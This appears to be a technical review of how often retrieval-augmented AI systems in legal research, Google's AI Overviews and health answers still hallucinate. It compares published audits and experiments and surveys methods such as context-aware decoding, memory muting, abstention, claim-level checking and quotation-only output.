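The study quotes and disputes a claim by Mike Dahn of Westlaw that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Whether he is right depends just as much on the definition of hallucination. In the full remark, which LawNext printed, Dahn went on to talk about made-up case names and statutes. He could be right about those even if a third of the answers contain some other error, and the study describes outright fabrication as only occasional.

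Dahn's more serious objection, in his post for Thomson Reuters, is that the study included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues reply that they chose hard questions because lawyers most need research for those. They wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the marketing suggested, not to estimate how often hallucinations occur in everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. Magesh and colleagues also found hallucinations on every type of question, including those from the bar exam.

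This counters the marketing but doesn't refute Dahn's point, so the 33 per cent figure can't be taken as the chance that a lawyer's next question will get a false answer. Outsiders can't verify the company's own figure of about 90 per cent accuracy, because the post gives no questions or answers to check.

The choice of questions can change the result as much as retrieval does. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58 per cent of legal questions in an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, which LLRX also summarizes, and on 43 per cent in the study by Magesh and colleagues. That 15-point difference is larger than the 10-point gap between GPT-4 and Westlaw in the Magesh study.

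All of these tools have changed since. In July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI tested ChatGPT with web search against several legal products. According to LLRX, ChatGPT was accurate 80 per cent of the time and the legal products 78 to 81 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for human lawyers.

### Eight systems, claim by claim

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built their own systems, which let them change one part at a time. They combined two search methods, BM25 and a vector search called E5, with four models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. The newest of these, GPT-5, is more than a year old. The systems answered 317 questions, in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked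 them.

Software then split each answer into claims and looked for support for each one. GPT-5 with BM25 did best overall, with at least one hallucinated claim in 8.3 per cent of its answers about the civil code and 20.1 per cent of those about the GDPR. The highest rates were 45.8 per cent on the civil code (Llama with BM25) and 48.3 per cent on the GDPR (Llama with E5).

These figures measure missing support more than falsehood. Das and colleagues define a hallucinated claim as one that is unsupported or contradicted, but the rates match those in their companion paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which describes the count more exactly. A claim counts as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, 49.6 per cent of claims were in the reference answer, 48.9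 per cent were supported only by a retrieved passage, and 1.5 per cent were supported by neither. The 48.9 per cent could include rules that GPT-5 applied to the wrong situation, but also plenty of correct detail that a short reference answer leaves out.

Changing only the search method made a large difference. On the GDPR, BM25 retrieved passages that covered 86.1 per cent of the points in the model answers, while E5's passages covered 65.4 per cent. GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 20.1 per cent of its answers with BM25 and 36.2 per cent with E5. The choice of language model also mattered. E5 found about the same share of the material for every model, but Llama made an unsupported claim in 48.3 per cent of its GDPR answers with E5, more than twice GPT-4's rate.

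Llama's other bad result is harder to interpret. BM25 should find the same passages for a question whichever model is answering it. Yet on the civil code, the passages it found covered about 65 per cent of the necessary points in the runs with Llama and Mixtral, and about 90 per cent in the runs with GPT-4 and GPT-5. Llama may therefore have received worse passages, and the figure of 45.8 per cent probably exaggerates how much worse it was than GPT-5.

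Das and colleagues also give "strict" rates, which count only claims that the evidence contradicts. The broad measure is supposed to include every contradicted claim, so the strict rate should never be higher than the broad rate. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6 per cent of answers, twice the broad rate. Several other systems show the same pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it.

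The companion paper suggests two possible reasons. The broad rate leaves out any wrong claim that a retrieved passage supports, and the strict count may include some of these. The checking software is also very poor at recognizing contradictions. A legal expert found seven contradictions among 453 valid claims about the GDPR, and the results Das and colleagues report imply that the software caught one of the seven and raised nearly 40 false alarms. The strict rates are therefore too unreliable to establish, for example, that GPT-5 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4, as the later paper proposes.

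### Questions with a false premise

One of the questions was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, and a good answer would include that correction. Many of the systems instead based their answers on the false premise.

The main set had only 13 questions with a false premise, too few for a firm conclusion. Mixtral with BM25 produced an unsupported claim on all five about the civil code, while GPT-5 with BM25 produced none on any of the 13. A different legal expert wrote 142 further questions by hand, which provided a better test. On the GDPR questions, all six systems that Das and colleagues tested did worse with a false premise than with a general research question. The rates ranged from 11.5 per cent for GPT-4 with E5 to 53.9 per cent for Llama with BM25. On the civil code questions, four of the six did worse.

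By contrast, Magesh and colleagues found that accuracy was highest on false-premise questions, and that a tendency to agree with the user contributed to no more than 6 per cent of any tool's hallucinated answers. LLRX cites this study when it lists such agreement among the most dangerous patterns, but judging by the study's figures, it was a minor cause. The grading may explain part of the difference, since for these questions the researchers also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. The commercial tools also did more than search once and pass the results to a model, and some of the extra steps may have caught the false premise.

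The expert's questions also changed which system did best. GPT-5 with BM25 had an unsupported claim in 33.8 per cent of its answers about the civil code, four times its rate on the main set. GPT-4 with E5 now had clearly the lowest rates, at 4.2 per cent on the GDPR and 8.5 per cent on the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held, and Llama did remain among the weakest, but someone relying on the main set would have chosen the wrong system for the expert's questions.

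### From claims to answers

On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 and GPT-4 with E5 both had an unsupported claim in 20.1 per cent of their answers, although GPT-5's claims were only half as likely to be unsupported. GPT-5 simply wrote much longer answers. If each claim has the same probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent of one another, then the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

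1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The term (1 − e)ⁿ is the probability that all n claims in an answer are right when each has an error rate of e. With an error rate of 2 per cent, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45 per cent chance. The table compares this formula with what Das and colleagues found.

| System and source | Unsupported claims | Claims per answer | Answers with an error, by the formula | Answers with an error, in fact |
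|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25, GDPR | 1.5% | 17.9 | 24% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4 with E5, GDPR | 3.0% | 6.9 | 19% | 20.1% |
| Llama with E5, GDPR | 9.5% | 9.2 | 60% | 48.3% |
| Llama with BM25, civil code | 17.9% | 6.1 | 70% | 45.8% |

The formula works well for the two GPT models but gives too high a figure for Llama, whose errors tended to cluster in the same answers. A failed search, for instance, can cause errors throughout one answer without affecting the others. Still, for most of the systems, most flawed answers contained only one unsupported claim.

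Answer length probably also explains part of the gap between the two big legal products. Lexis+ AI's answers averaged 219 words, and 17 per cent of them contained hallucinations. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, and 33 per cent did. If Westlaw made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, we would expect hallucinations in about 26 per cent of its answers, so length could account for a little more than half of the difference.

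An error rate per claim and an error rate per answer can both be correct and still give very different impressions. A company will naturally prefer the rate per claim. That rate is also more useful to a reader who wants a single fact from an answer, but a reader who acts on the whole answer needs the rate per answer.

### Google's AI Overviews

In a much larger study of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them returned an overview. Overviews appeared for 64.7 per cent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 per cent of the rest. The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited.

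| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, clearly or in broader terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a cited page says it only loops around) |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page says 2023) |
| Not found in the text of the cited pages | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

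The second and third groups make up the 4.1 per cent that Xu and colleagues describe as contradicted by or in conflict with the sources. The 7.0 per cent is less certain because their software could not read social media pages. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone supplied nearly 13 per cent of the citations. If an overview took a claim from a video, the software may have marked the claim as missing. Paywalls could have had the same effect on a smaller scale.

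The checker did well in a small test. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which rated a claim as better supported than it was. But the test included only 20 verdicts of each type, so the checker could have missed a fair number of errors among the 83,000 claims it rated as clearly supported.

An average overview makes about 13 claims. If 11 per cent of claims are unsupported, the formula predicts that 78 per cent of overviews contain at least one unsupported claim. For claims that the sources contradict or dispute, the figure is 42 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because errors are likely to cluster. If they clustered as much as Llama's did on the civil code, about half of the overviews would still contain an unsupported claim. Many of those claims would be trivial. Half of the searches were about sport, and a mistake about where to buy festival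 tickets would harm few people.

Better sources would not solve the problem. The sites the overviews cited scored 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the first page. But Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source was largely independent of whether it supported the claims. Google has blamed errors partly on a lack of good pages and partly on misreading, and this result fits misreading better.

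Other search products seem to have done worse. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of models with web access in which between 50 and 90 per cent of statements lacked full support, and an audit of ChatGPT Search that found confident misattribution in most cases tested. The methods differ too much to rank the products. None of these figures measures how many claims were false, and the AXS claim, for example, may well be true.

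### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked the answers for correctness as well as support. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI, in which doctors wrote separate marking criteria for each question. An answer can earn points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viruses, for example, or lose them for advising a double dose of a blood thinner after a missed one.

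Google returned an overview for 96.4 per cent of the questions. Only half of the statements in these overviews had a citation that the researchers could check, and another 20.8 per cent were factual claims with no citation. Software found support for 47.1 per cent of the statements they could check. The software was stricter than human reviewers, and after correcting for this the researchers estimate that 56.7 per cent had support, with a range of 45.3 to 68.6 per cent. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

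Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different checker to explain why this figure is so much lower than the 89 per cent that Xu and colleagues found. The two teams also seem to have tested different things. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page that the overview cited, so a claim passed if any of about eight pages supported it. Agnoli and colleagues judged each statement by its own citations and counted statements without citations separately. The first method tests whether the overview as a whole is supported by its sources, while the second is closer to what a reader finds by clicking the link beside a sentence.

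GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against the doctors' criteria. They earned 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 per cent for completeness. These scores look worse than they are, because 89 per cent of the lost accuracy points were for omissions and only 11 per cent for errors. The criteria were also meant for chatbots, which write longer answers. A longer overview would cover more of what the doctors wanted, but it would also contain more claims that could be wrong. In emergencies, 94.9 per cent of the overviews gave the right urgency for seeking care.

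Some of the errors were still serious. The doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2 per cent of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them. One such claim was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

The results looked much better under a more general criterion, that the answer contain no factual errors, which 93.4 per cent of overviews passed. But 28 per cent of those that passed contained one of the specific claims the doctors had warned about. The same model did both kinds of marking, and it evidently missed errors under the general criterion that it caught when given specific claims to look for. This is a reason to distrust low error rates from any automatic check that isn't given the possible errors to look for.

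The most surprising result is that overviews whose statements matched their sources scored no better on accuracy than the others (a correlation of 0.01). With only three or four checkable statements per overview and an imperfect checker, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it should have detected a strong one. Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations. The source pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Google's model, Gemini, may answer mostly from parametric memory, or it may write the answer first and find the citations afterwards. They add that only a comparison of Gemini with and without retrieval could distinguish between these explanations.

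### The same model with and without retrieval

None of these audits measures what retrieval does, because that takes two numbers:

effect of retrieval = error rate with retrieval − error rate without it

where the model, the questions and the instructions stay the same. An audit of a finished product supplies only the first number. If the next version of AI Overviews makes half as many errors, the search may have improved, or the model may have, and an outsider can't tell which.

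Comparing health overviews with and without citations doesn't show whether retrieval made a difference. The 320 without citations scored 40.4 per cent for accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39.2 per cent. An overview without citations may still have drawn on retrieved pages, and Agnoli and colleagues found that citations were more often missing when questions were long, complex or risky.

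A randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarizes, has a similar limitation, because the two tools it tested differed in much more than retrieval. In the trial, 127 law students were given legal tasks. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, handed in work with about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial is closer to real use than any of the audits because it measured finished work, after the students had had a chance to catch the errors.

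Comparing Westlaw with GPT-4 gives a closer test of retrieval, since the Westlaw tool appeared to run on GPT-4. Westlaw hallucinated in 33 per cent of its answers and GPT-4 in 43 per cent. The difference may not be due entirely to retrieval and the other features Thomson Reuters had added, because the two systems had different instructions. A model that has to cite case law from memory is also bound to get some citations wrong, and the study counted these as hallucinations even when the answer was correct.

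The clearest evidence comes from experiments that compare the same models with and without search. In a test by Thakur and colleagues on the video game *Minecraft*, a single search nearly tripled accuracy on answerable questions and more than tripled how often models correctly declined to answer the others. Some of the models were recent, but the researchers had chosen details of the game that models were unlikely to remember.

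By contrast, in the experiment by Elchafei and colleagues, adding retrieved passages barely improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on complex medical questions. The model is old and the score is crude, but the difference makes sense. Models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so a search adds less for medical questions than it does for a new item in a game. On that reasoning, retrieval should help most with recent events, obscure cases and private documents, and least with common health questions. This may also be why accuracy and support were unrelated in the health overviews. If Gemini had learned most of the relevant facts in training, a sentence could be correct even when its source didn't support it.

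Google could test this directly by running the same health questions through the same version of Gemini with search turned off. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis could do the same with their legal tools. Outsiders can't run this test because they have no way to turn off search in these products, and the companies don't say exactly which model and instructions they use.

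## Can invention be held back when facts are wanted?

Retrieval gives a model better material, but the model can still add things that none of its sources contain. Developers who want only facts can change the model, change how software picks its tokens, or check what it writes instead. Changing the model might make it worse at fiction, because whatever leads it to invent a father for a lighthouse keeper in a factual answer may also help it write a good story about her.

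### Creativity and error inside a model

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that contribute to both creativity and hallucination. They used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated each attention head as one component and split each layer's feed-forward network, which holds much of the model's stored knowledge, into four components. They then replaced each component's output, one component at a time, with its average over many inputs, so that it no longer responded to the particular text.

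The researchers used two story tests to find which components mattered for creative writing. In one, the model had to write up to five sentences using three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", without telling the obvious story about filling a car. Software scored each story for surprise, measured as the average difference in meaning between one sentence and the next. In the other, GPT-4 judged stories that had to meet long lists of constraints. The researchers ranked the components by how much creativity fell without each one and kept the top ten.

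They then averaged out these ten components, one at a time, while the models answered 2,000 questions from each of two factual tests. As a control, they did the same with 200 randomly chosen components. Averaging out several of the ten improved accuracy far more than averaging out the random ones did. Llama, for example, had named Venus as the planet with the solar system's largest volcano, but answered Mars after the change. The control makes luck an unlikely explanation, although the published results cover only those of the ten that outperformed the random components.

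Some of the corrections are less impressive than they first appear. When asked which country hosted the 2006 World Cup, Qwen originally answered Italy, which won it. Averaging out any one of three components changed the answer to Germany, so the two answers may already have been nearly tied. Another correction changed "1645" to "1640s" because the question was about a decade, which improved the form of the answer more than its accuracy.

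The team's steering experiment shows the trade-off more clearly. They had each model write stories for 50 sets of words, once with the creative instruction and once with a plain one. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the plain stories from its average in the creative ones. The result is a list of numbers, called a "creativity direction", that software can add to or subtract from the model's calculations at every token.

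| Steering | Llama: correct answers | Llama: surprise | Qwen: correct answers | Qwen: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from creativity | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| None | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Towards creativity | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 or 5 points and reduced surprise by about a quarter. Steering towards it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points and raised surprise by only 5 per cent, which looks more like general damage than a trade-off between the two. The effect was also uneven. At a slightly weaker setting, Llama's stories lost 29 per cent of their surprise, but its accuracy didn't change.

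Glazer and colleagues also built a "hallucination direction" from the models' right and wrong answers. Its similarity to the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction for positive and negative film reviews had no such similarity to either. The researchers conclude that creativity and hallucination share mechanisms, so suppressing one through these components will also reduce the other.

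Part of this may be because both directions reflect how far a model is from its most predictable output. The creative instruction ruled out the most predictable story, and a model's wrong answers probably come mostly from questions where it gives no answer a much higher probability than the others. Reducing hallucination also doesn't always reduce creativity. Banerjee and colleagues found that Chain of Verification made most models slightly more creative, although DoLa usually made them slightly less so.

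The experiment also tested only parametric memory, with no retrieved text, so the results don't show whether the same components lead a model to stray from a passage it has been given. Even if there is a trade-off within one setting, a developer with access to the model could use different settings for different tasks, steering away from creativity for factual questions and leaving the model unsteered for fiction. The gain would be modest, since Llama still got 46 per cent of the questions wrong at its most accurate setting.

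### Amplifying the passage

Context-aware decoding targets grounding directly and needs no change to the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed running the model twice for every token, once with the retrieved context and once with the question alone. Software then boosts the tokens that the context made more likely:

new probability of y ∝ p(y | x, z) × [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]^α

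Here x is the request, z is the retrieved context, y is a possible next token and α sets the strength of the boost. The sign ∝ means that software rescales the results so they add up to one. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary probabilities.

In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an early LLaMA model still answers that the country has won two. Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only candidates, with the probabilities below, and α is 1.

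| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Question and document | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Context-aware score | 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 |
| Rescaled | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The document had made "Three" four times as likely but left it slightly behind, and the boost puts it ahead. On passages where researchers had swapped the answer for a different name, the boost raised the share of cases in which LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. That is a big improvement for an old model, but it still missed most of the swapped names.

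The formula favors answers that the context makes more probable, even if their probability remains low, and this can overturn a right answer. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The context named Michael Gambon, and the model answered correctly both with and without it. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died. Suppose the context lowers Gambon's probability from 0.98 to 0.85 and raises Harris's from 0.02 to 0.15. The scores are then 0.74 for Gambon and 1.13 for Harris, so the formula selects Harris even though the model gave Gambon a much higher probability in both runs.

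Tao and Agrawal propose a gate that closes when the runs with and without the context give similar probabilities and the run without it strongly favours one token. The software then ignores the context when choosing the next token. Otherwise it mostly uses the ordinary probabilities with the context, applying the boost to only 1 or 2 per cent of tokens. If the software always picks the likeliest token, closing the gate guarantees the same choice the model would have made without the context. The guarantee preserves what the model would say from memory, whether or not the sources support it, and the gate doesn't always close when it should. In a test of 100 questions with misleading contexts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama got 50 right without the context, 29 with it and 31 with the gate.

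Tao and Agrawal found that the newer and larger models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini also lost some correct answers when given a context that didn't settle the question. They couldn't try their remedy on these models because it needs token probabilities that their public interfaces don't provide.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised the models' average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what they had learned. On ordinary passages, it lowered the average score by 2.1 points and made the models get 7.1 per cent of the answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

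Their alternative boosts the influence of the passage and the instruction separately. At each token, software compares the full prompt with two variants, one with a passage from another question and one that instructs the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Swapping the passage typically changed the models' probabilities about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did, but the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the models' memory. Boosting the instruction twice as strongly as the passage could therefore help with conflicts without changing much else. The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones.

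These gains need careful reading, because a model is counted as successful on a contradictory passage when it repeats the passage's false answer. If a retrieved document gives the wrong drug dose, the method makes the model more likely to repeat it. When passages lacked the answer and the prompt asked for "unknown", the method raised the share of such replies only from 44.1 to 50.0 per cent. It also requires running the model three times for every token.

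### Turning down memory

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken the competing influence instead. They found that feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B were more active for answers that contradicted an accurate passage than for answers that agreed with it. Their method multiplies the activity of the eight most affected networks by a number between 0 and 1. They chose 0, which switches those networks off.

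Further training then rewards the muted model for giving the right answer with the passage, and also for assigning that answer a higher probability with the passage than without it, by a set margin. Search agents rewarded only for right answers have no such incentive, because an answer from memory gets the same reward.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on questions that the model tended to get wrong from memory, supplying a correct passage with each one. Averaged over six sets of questions, the score for giving the passage's answer rose from 63.4 to 69.5 per cent, and the score for repeating the mistaken memory fell from 10.9 to 6.2. Most of the improvement came from the training. With training alone, the scores were 69.5 and 7.0, so switching off the networks made the model slightly less likely to repeat its old mistakes and hardly any more likely to use the passage.

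Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, object to suppressing a model's memory at all. They argue that doing so also weakens the model's ability to understand what it reads, so it stops giving the answer it remembers but picks the wrong one from the text. They counted both kinds of error on two sets of questions with altered passages.

| Method | MuSiQue: kept to memory | MuSiQue: misread the passage | SQuAD: kept to memory | SQuAD: misread the passage |
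|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompt that stresses the passage | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Altered decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

The pattern fits the objection, and with altered decoding the extra misreadings outnumber the errors it prevented. But there are other kinds of error too, and the effect on overall accuracy was mixed. In the main results, the two decoding methods tested raised Llama's accuracy on both sets by 2 to 5 points and lowered Mistral's by up to 4.

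Zhang and colleagues didn't test ParamMute, but its developers' measurements bear on the objection. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability and is 1 when it gives every token a probability of 1. With the passage available, the right answer's perplexity rose from 7.35 to 46.89 after muting, then fell to 1.62 after training. Muting therefore made the right answer less probable even with the passage there, and training more than reversed the effect. Without the passage, the finished model's perplexity was too high to measure. The model would probably do badly on a question like the one about *Claudine's Return*, where the documents supply half of the answer and memory has to supply the rest. Dassen and colleagues found that memory-related activity was stronger for correct citations, which is another reason not to treat that activity as mere interference.

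Zhang and colleagues' system, FaithfulRAG, has the model write down its own claims about the question before it answers. Software then finds the parts of the passage closest to those claims, where any disagreement is likely to appear. The model drafts an answer from these parts, checks whether they are enough and brings in the rest of the passage if not. Llama's accuracy on the altered passages rose from 67.8 to 79.9 per cent on one set and from 69.5 to 86.3 per cent on the other. It also rose by more than a percentage point on unaltered passages, where context-aware decoding lowered it. With Qwen2.5-7B the advantage was less clear, and on MuSiQue a reworded prompt did slightly better (78.7 per cent against 78.0). FaithfulRAG also requires several more calls to the model for each question.

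These methods only shift probabilities. The model can still make claims that the passage doesn't support, and it becomes more likely to repeat any false claims the passage contains. A firmer limit requires a mechanism that can reject an answer.

### Declining the risky questions

The bluntest check is to withhold an answer that looks likely to be wrong. Joren and colleagues found that declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would throw away many right answers, so they built a more selective method. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. The answering model estimates its chance of being right, either by stating a probability or by producing 20 answers and judging them repeatedly. A simple statistical formula combines the label and this estimate into a risk score, and the system declines to answer if the score passes a threshold.

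Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declines 30 of them, 20 that it would have got wrong and 10 that it would have got right, it gets 50 of the remaining 70 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60 to 71 per cent, but 10 questions it would have answered correctly go unanswered. A hospital might accept losing even more correct answers to avoid errors, while a trivia app might not accept losing any.

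In tests, the method raised accuracy among answered questions by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models from 2024. On HotpotQA, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70 per cent of the questions, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy by more than 5 points over using confidence alone. The label did not help on Musique, where Gemma 27B got only 18.4 per cent right. The researchers also tried training models to write "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

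The method lets users control the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. The trade-off will hold only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the formula. A false document can be sufficient, so the report that Madrid hosted the 2024 Olympics would pass. The method also accepts or rejects each answer as a whole, which suits the short answers in these tests but is a poor fit for a page of text with one invented clause.

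### Checking claim by claim

Long answers need to be checked in smaller pieces. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) split 916 suspect answers into 7,926 atomic claims and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare each claim with the source. They tried three fixes for the claims it flagged: deleting them, replacing them with text from the source, or having a model rewrite them.

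One flagged claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both facts. The quoting method replaced it with "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and the rewriting method produced "She could face 15 years in prison". If a replacement failed a further check against the source, software dropped the claim.

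Three models, one of them the same Qwen model, then judged whether the repaired answers still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty, Qwen judge | Still faulty, Llama judge | Still faulty, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Quote the source | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

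The judges agreed on little besides the order of the methods. They were probably too harsh, since people had found fault with only 81 per cent of the original answers. The checker caught 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims that people had marked. The 171 it missed could affect at most 19 per cent of the answers, although software couldn't match about 1,000 other claims to the human marks.

The checker's main weakness was false alarms. Three in five of its flags were on claims that people had not marked, and the repairs changed 83.5 per cent of the answers that people considered clean. Even at the most lenient setting the team tried, more than half of the flags were wrong. An earlier filter had also passed 203 other faulty answers, so they never reached the checker.

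A stronger model isn't automatically a reliable checker. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a frontier model called Astra checked 45 claims from each of 11 datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, ranged from 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, to 88 per cent. Several datasets supplied fewer than ten unsupported claims, so the figures for individual datasets are rough.

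The evidence a checker is given may matter more. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 87.3 per cent of 63 claims correctly with the right evidence, 81.0 per cent with no evidence and 38.1 per cent with the results of a simple word search. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may have been fair reports that the search results did not settle the claim. On 55 claims about climate, the model judged 70.9 per cent correctly with the right evidence and 60.0 per cent with the search results, a much smaller gap.

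Checkers can also overrate unsupported claims. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment with altered facts, one checker gave a higher average support score to claims Qwen2.5-7B had made from memory (0.329) than to those it had taken from the passages (0.214), even though no cited passage contained the value from memory.

If two checkers disagree about which claims are unsupported, the developer has to decide how much good text to give up. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool for Reddit. One flagged 28.8 per cent of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0 per cent. Removing every claim that either checker flagged would delete 31.1 per cent of the claims, while removing only those that both flagged would delete 8.7 per cent and leave more errors in.

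Statistics can turn a fallible check into a limited guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a filter that scores each claim by

score = similarity(question, document) × similarity(claim, document)

and keeps the highest score over all the documents. If a document scores 0.9 for the question and 0.8 for the claim, the claim gets 0.72. The developer sets the cut-off on a sample of labelled claims. Conformal methods choose it so that unsupported claims should survive in no more than a chosen share of answers, provided that new questions resemble the sample.

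In this case a language model supplies the labels, so the guarantee covers only what that model would reject. Similarity is also a crude guide to whether a source supports a claim. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1937" will get nearly the same score from any document about the bridge. A filter that relies on such a score to meet a strict target may need to delete a lot of accurate text.

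Even a perfect checker would examine only the claims an answer makes. Every claim in an answer about a drug could pass the check, and the answer could still leave out the drug's most dangerous side effect.

### Quoting only

If a system may show only words copied from its sources, an ordinary text search can replace the judgement about support. The search can check each extract perfectly and reject any that fail, which guarantees that the words shown appear in the named source. Boosting or muting can't guarantee this. The claim about Edith Marr's father could never appear, because the passage doesn't contain it.

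A system that only quotes its sources cannot give an answer that nobody has already written down. If a source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album, it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, but the system can only show the two dates and leave the subtraction to the reader. The quoting repair that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested gives some idea of how much is lost. Software found acceptable replacement text for only 766 of the 3,014 flagged claims. Those claims were already suspect, so a system that started from quotations might do better.

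An exact quotation can still mislead. In one of those repairs, software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a quoted complaint about its menu. Mismatches like this may be one reason the judges found more fault with quoting than with deleting.

Careful selection of quotations can do more harm. Suppose a trial report reads: "The drug helped patients under 40. Across all patients, it had no effect." Quoting only the first sentence passes the test. Quoting an argument that a court went on to reject would also pass, as would quoting the sentence that wrongly places the 2024 Olympics in Madrid. Catching these errors means reading the surrounding text and comparing sources, which requires the judgement that quotation was supposed to avoid.

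### Checking part of a text

Checks outside the model don't change the components that Glazer and colleagues linked to story writing, so a developer can turn the checks off when someone asks for fiction. The developer can also apply them to only part of a text. A novelist who wants an invented father but accurate dates could have software extract the dates from each draft and compare them with the notes on Carrow Point. The software would ignore the two cups that Marr sets out all winter, but it would mark for correction a scene that has her keeping the light in 1911. Because the father is meant to be invented, the software would have to accept details that are missing from the notes and reject only those that contradict them.
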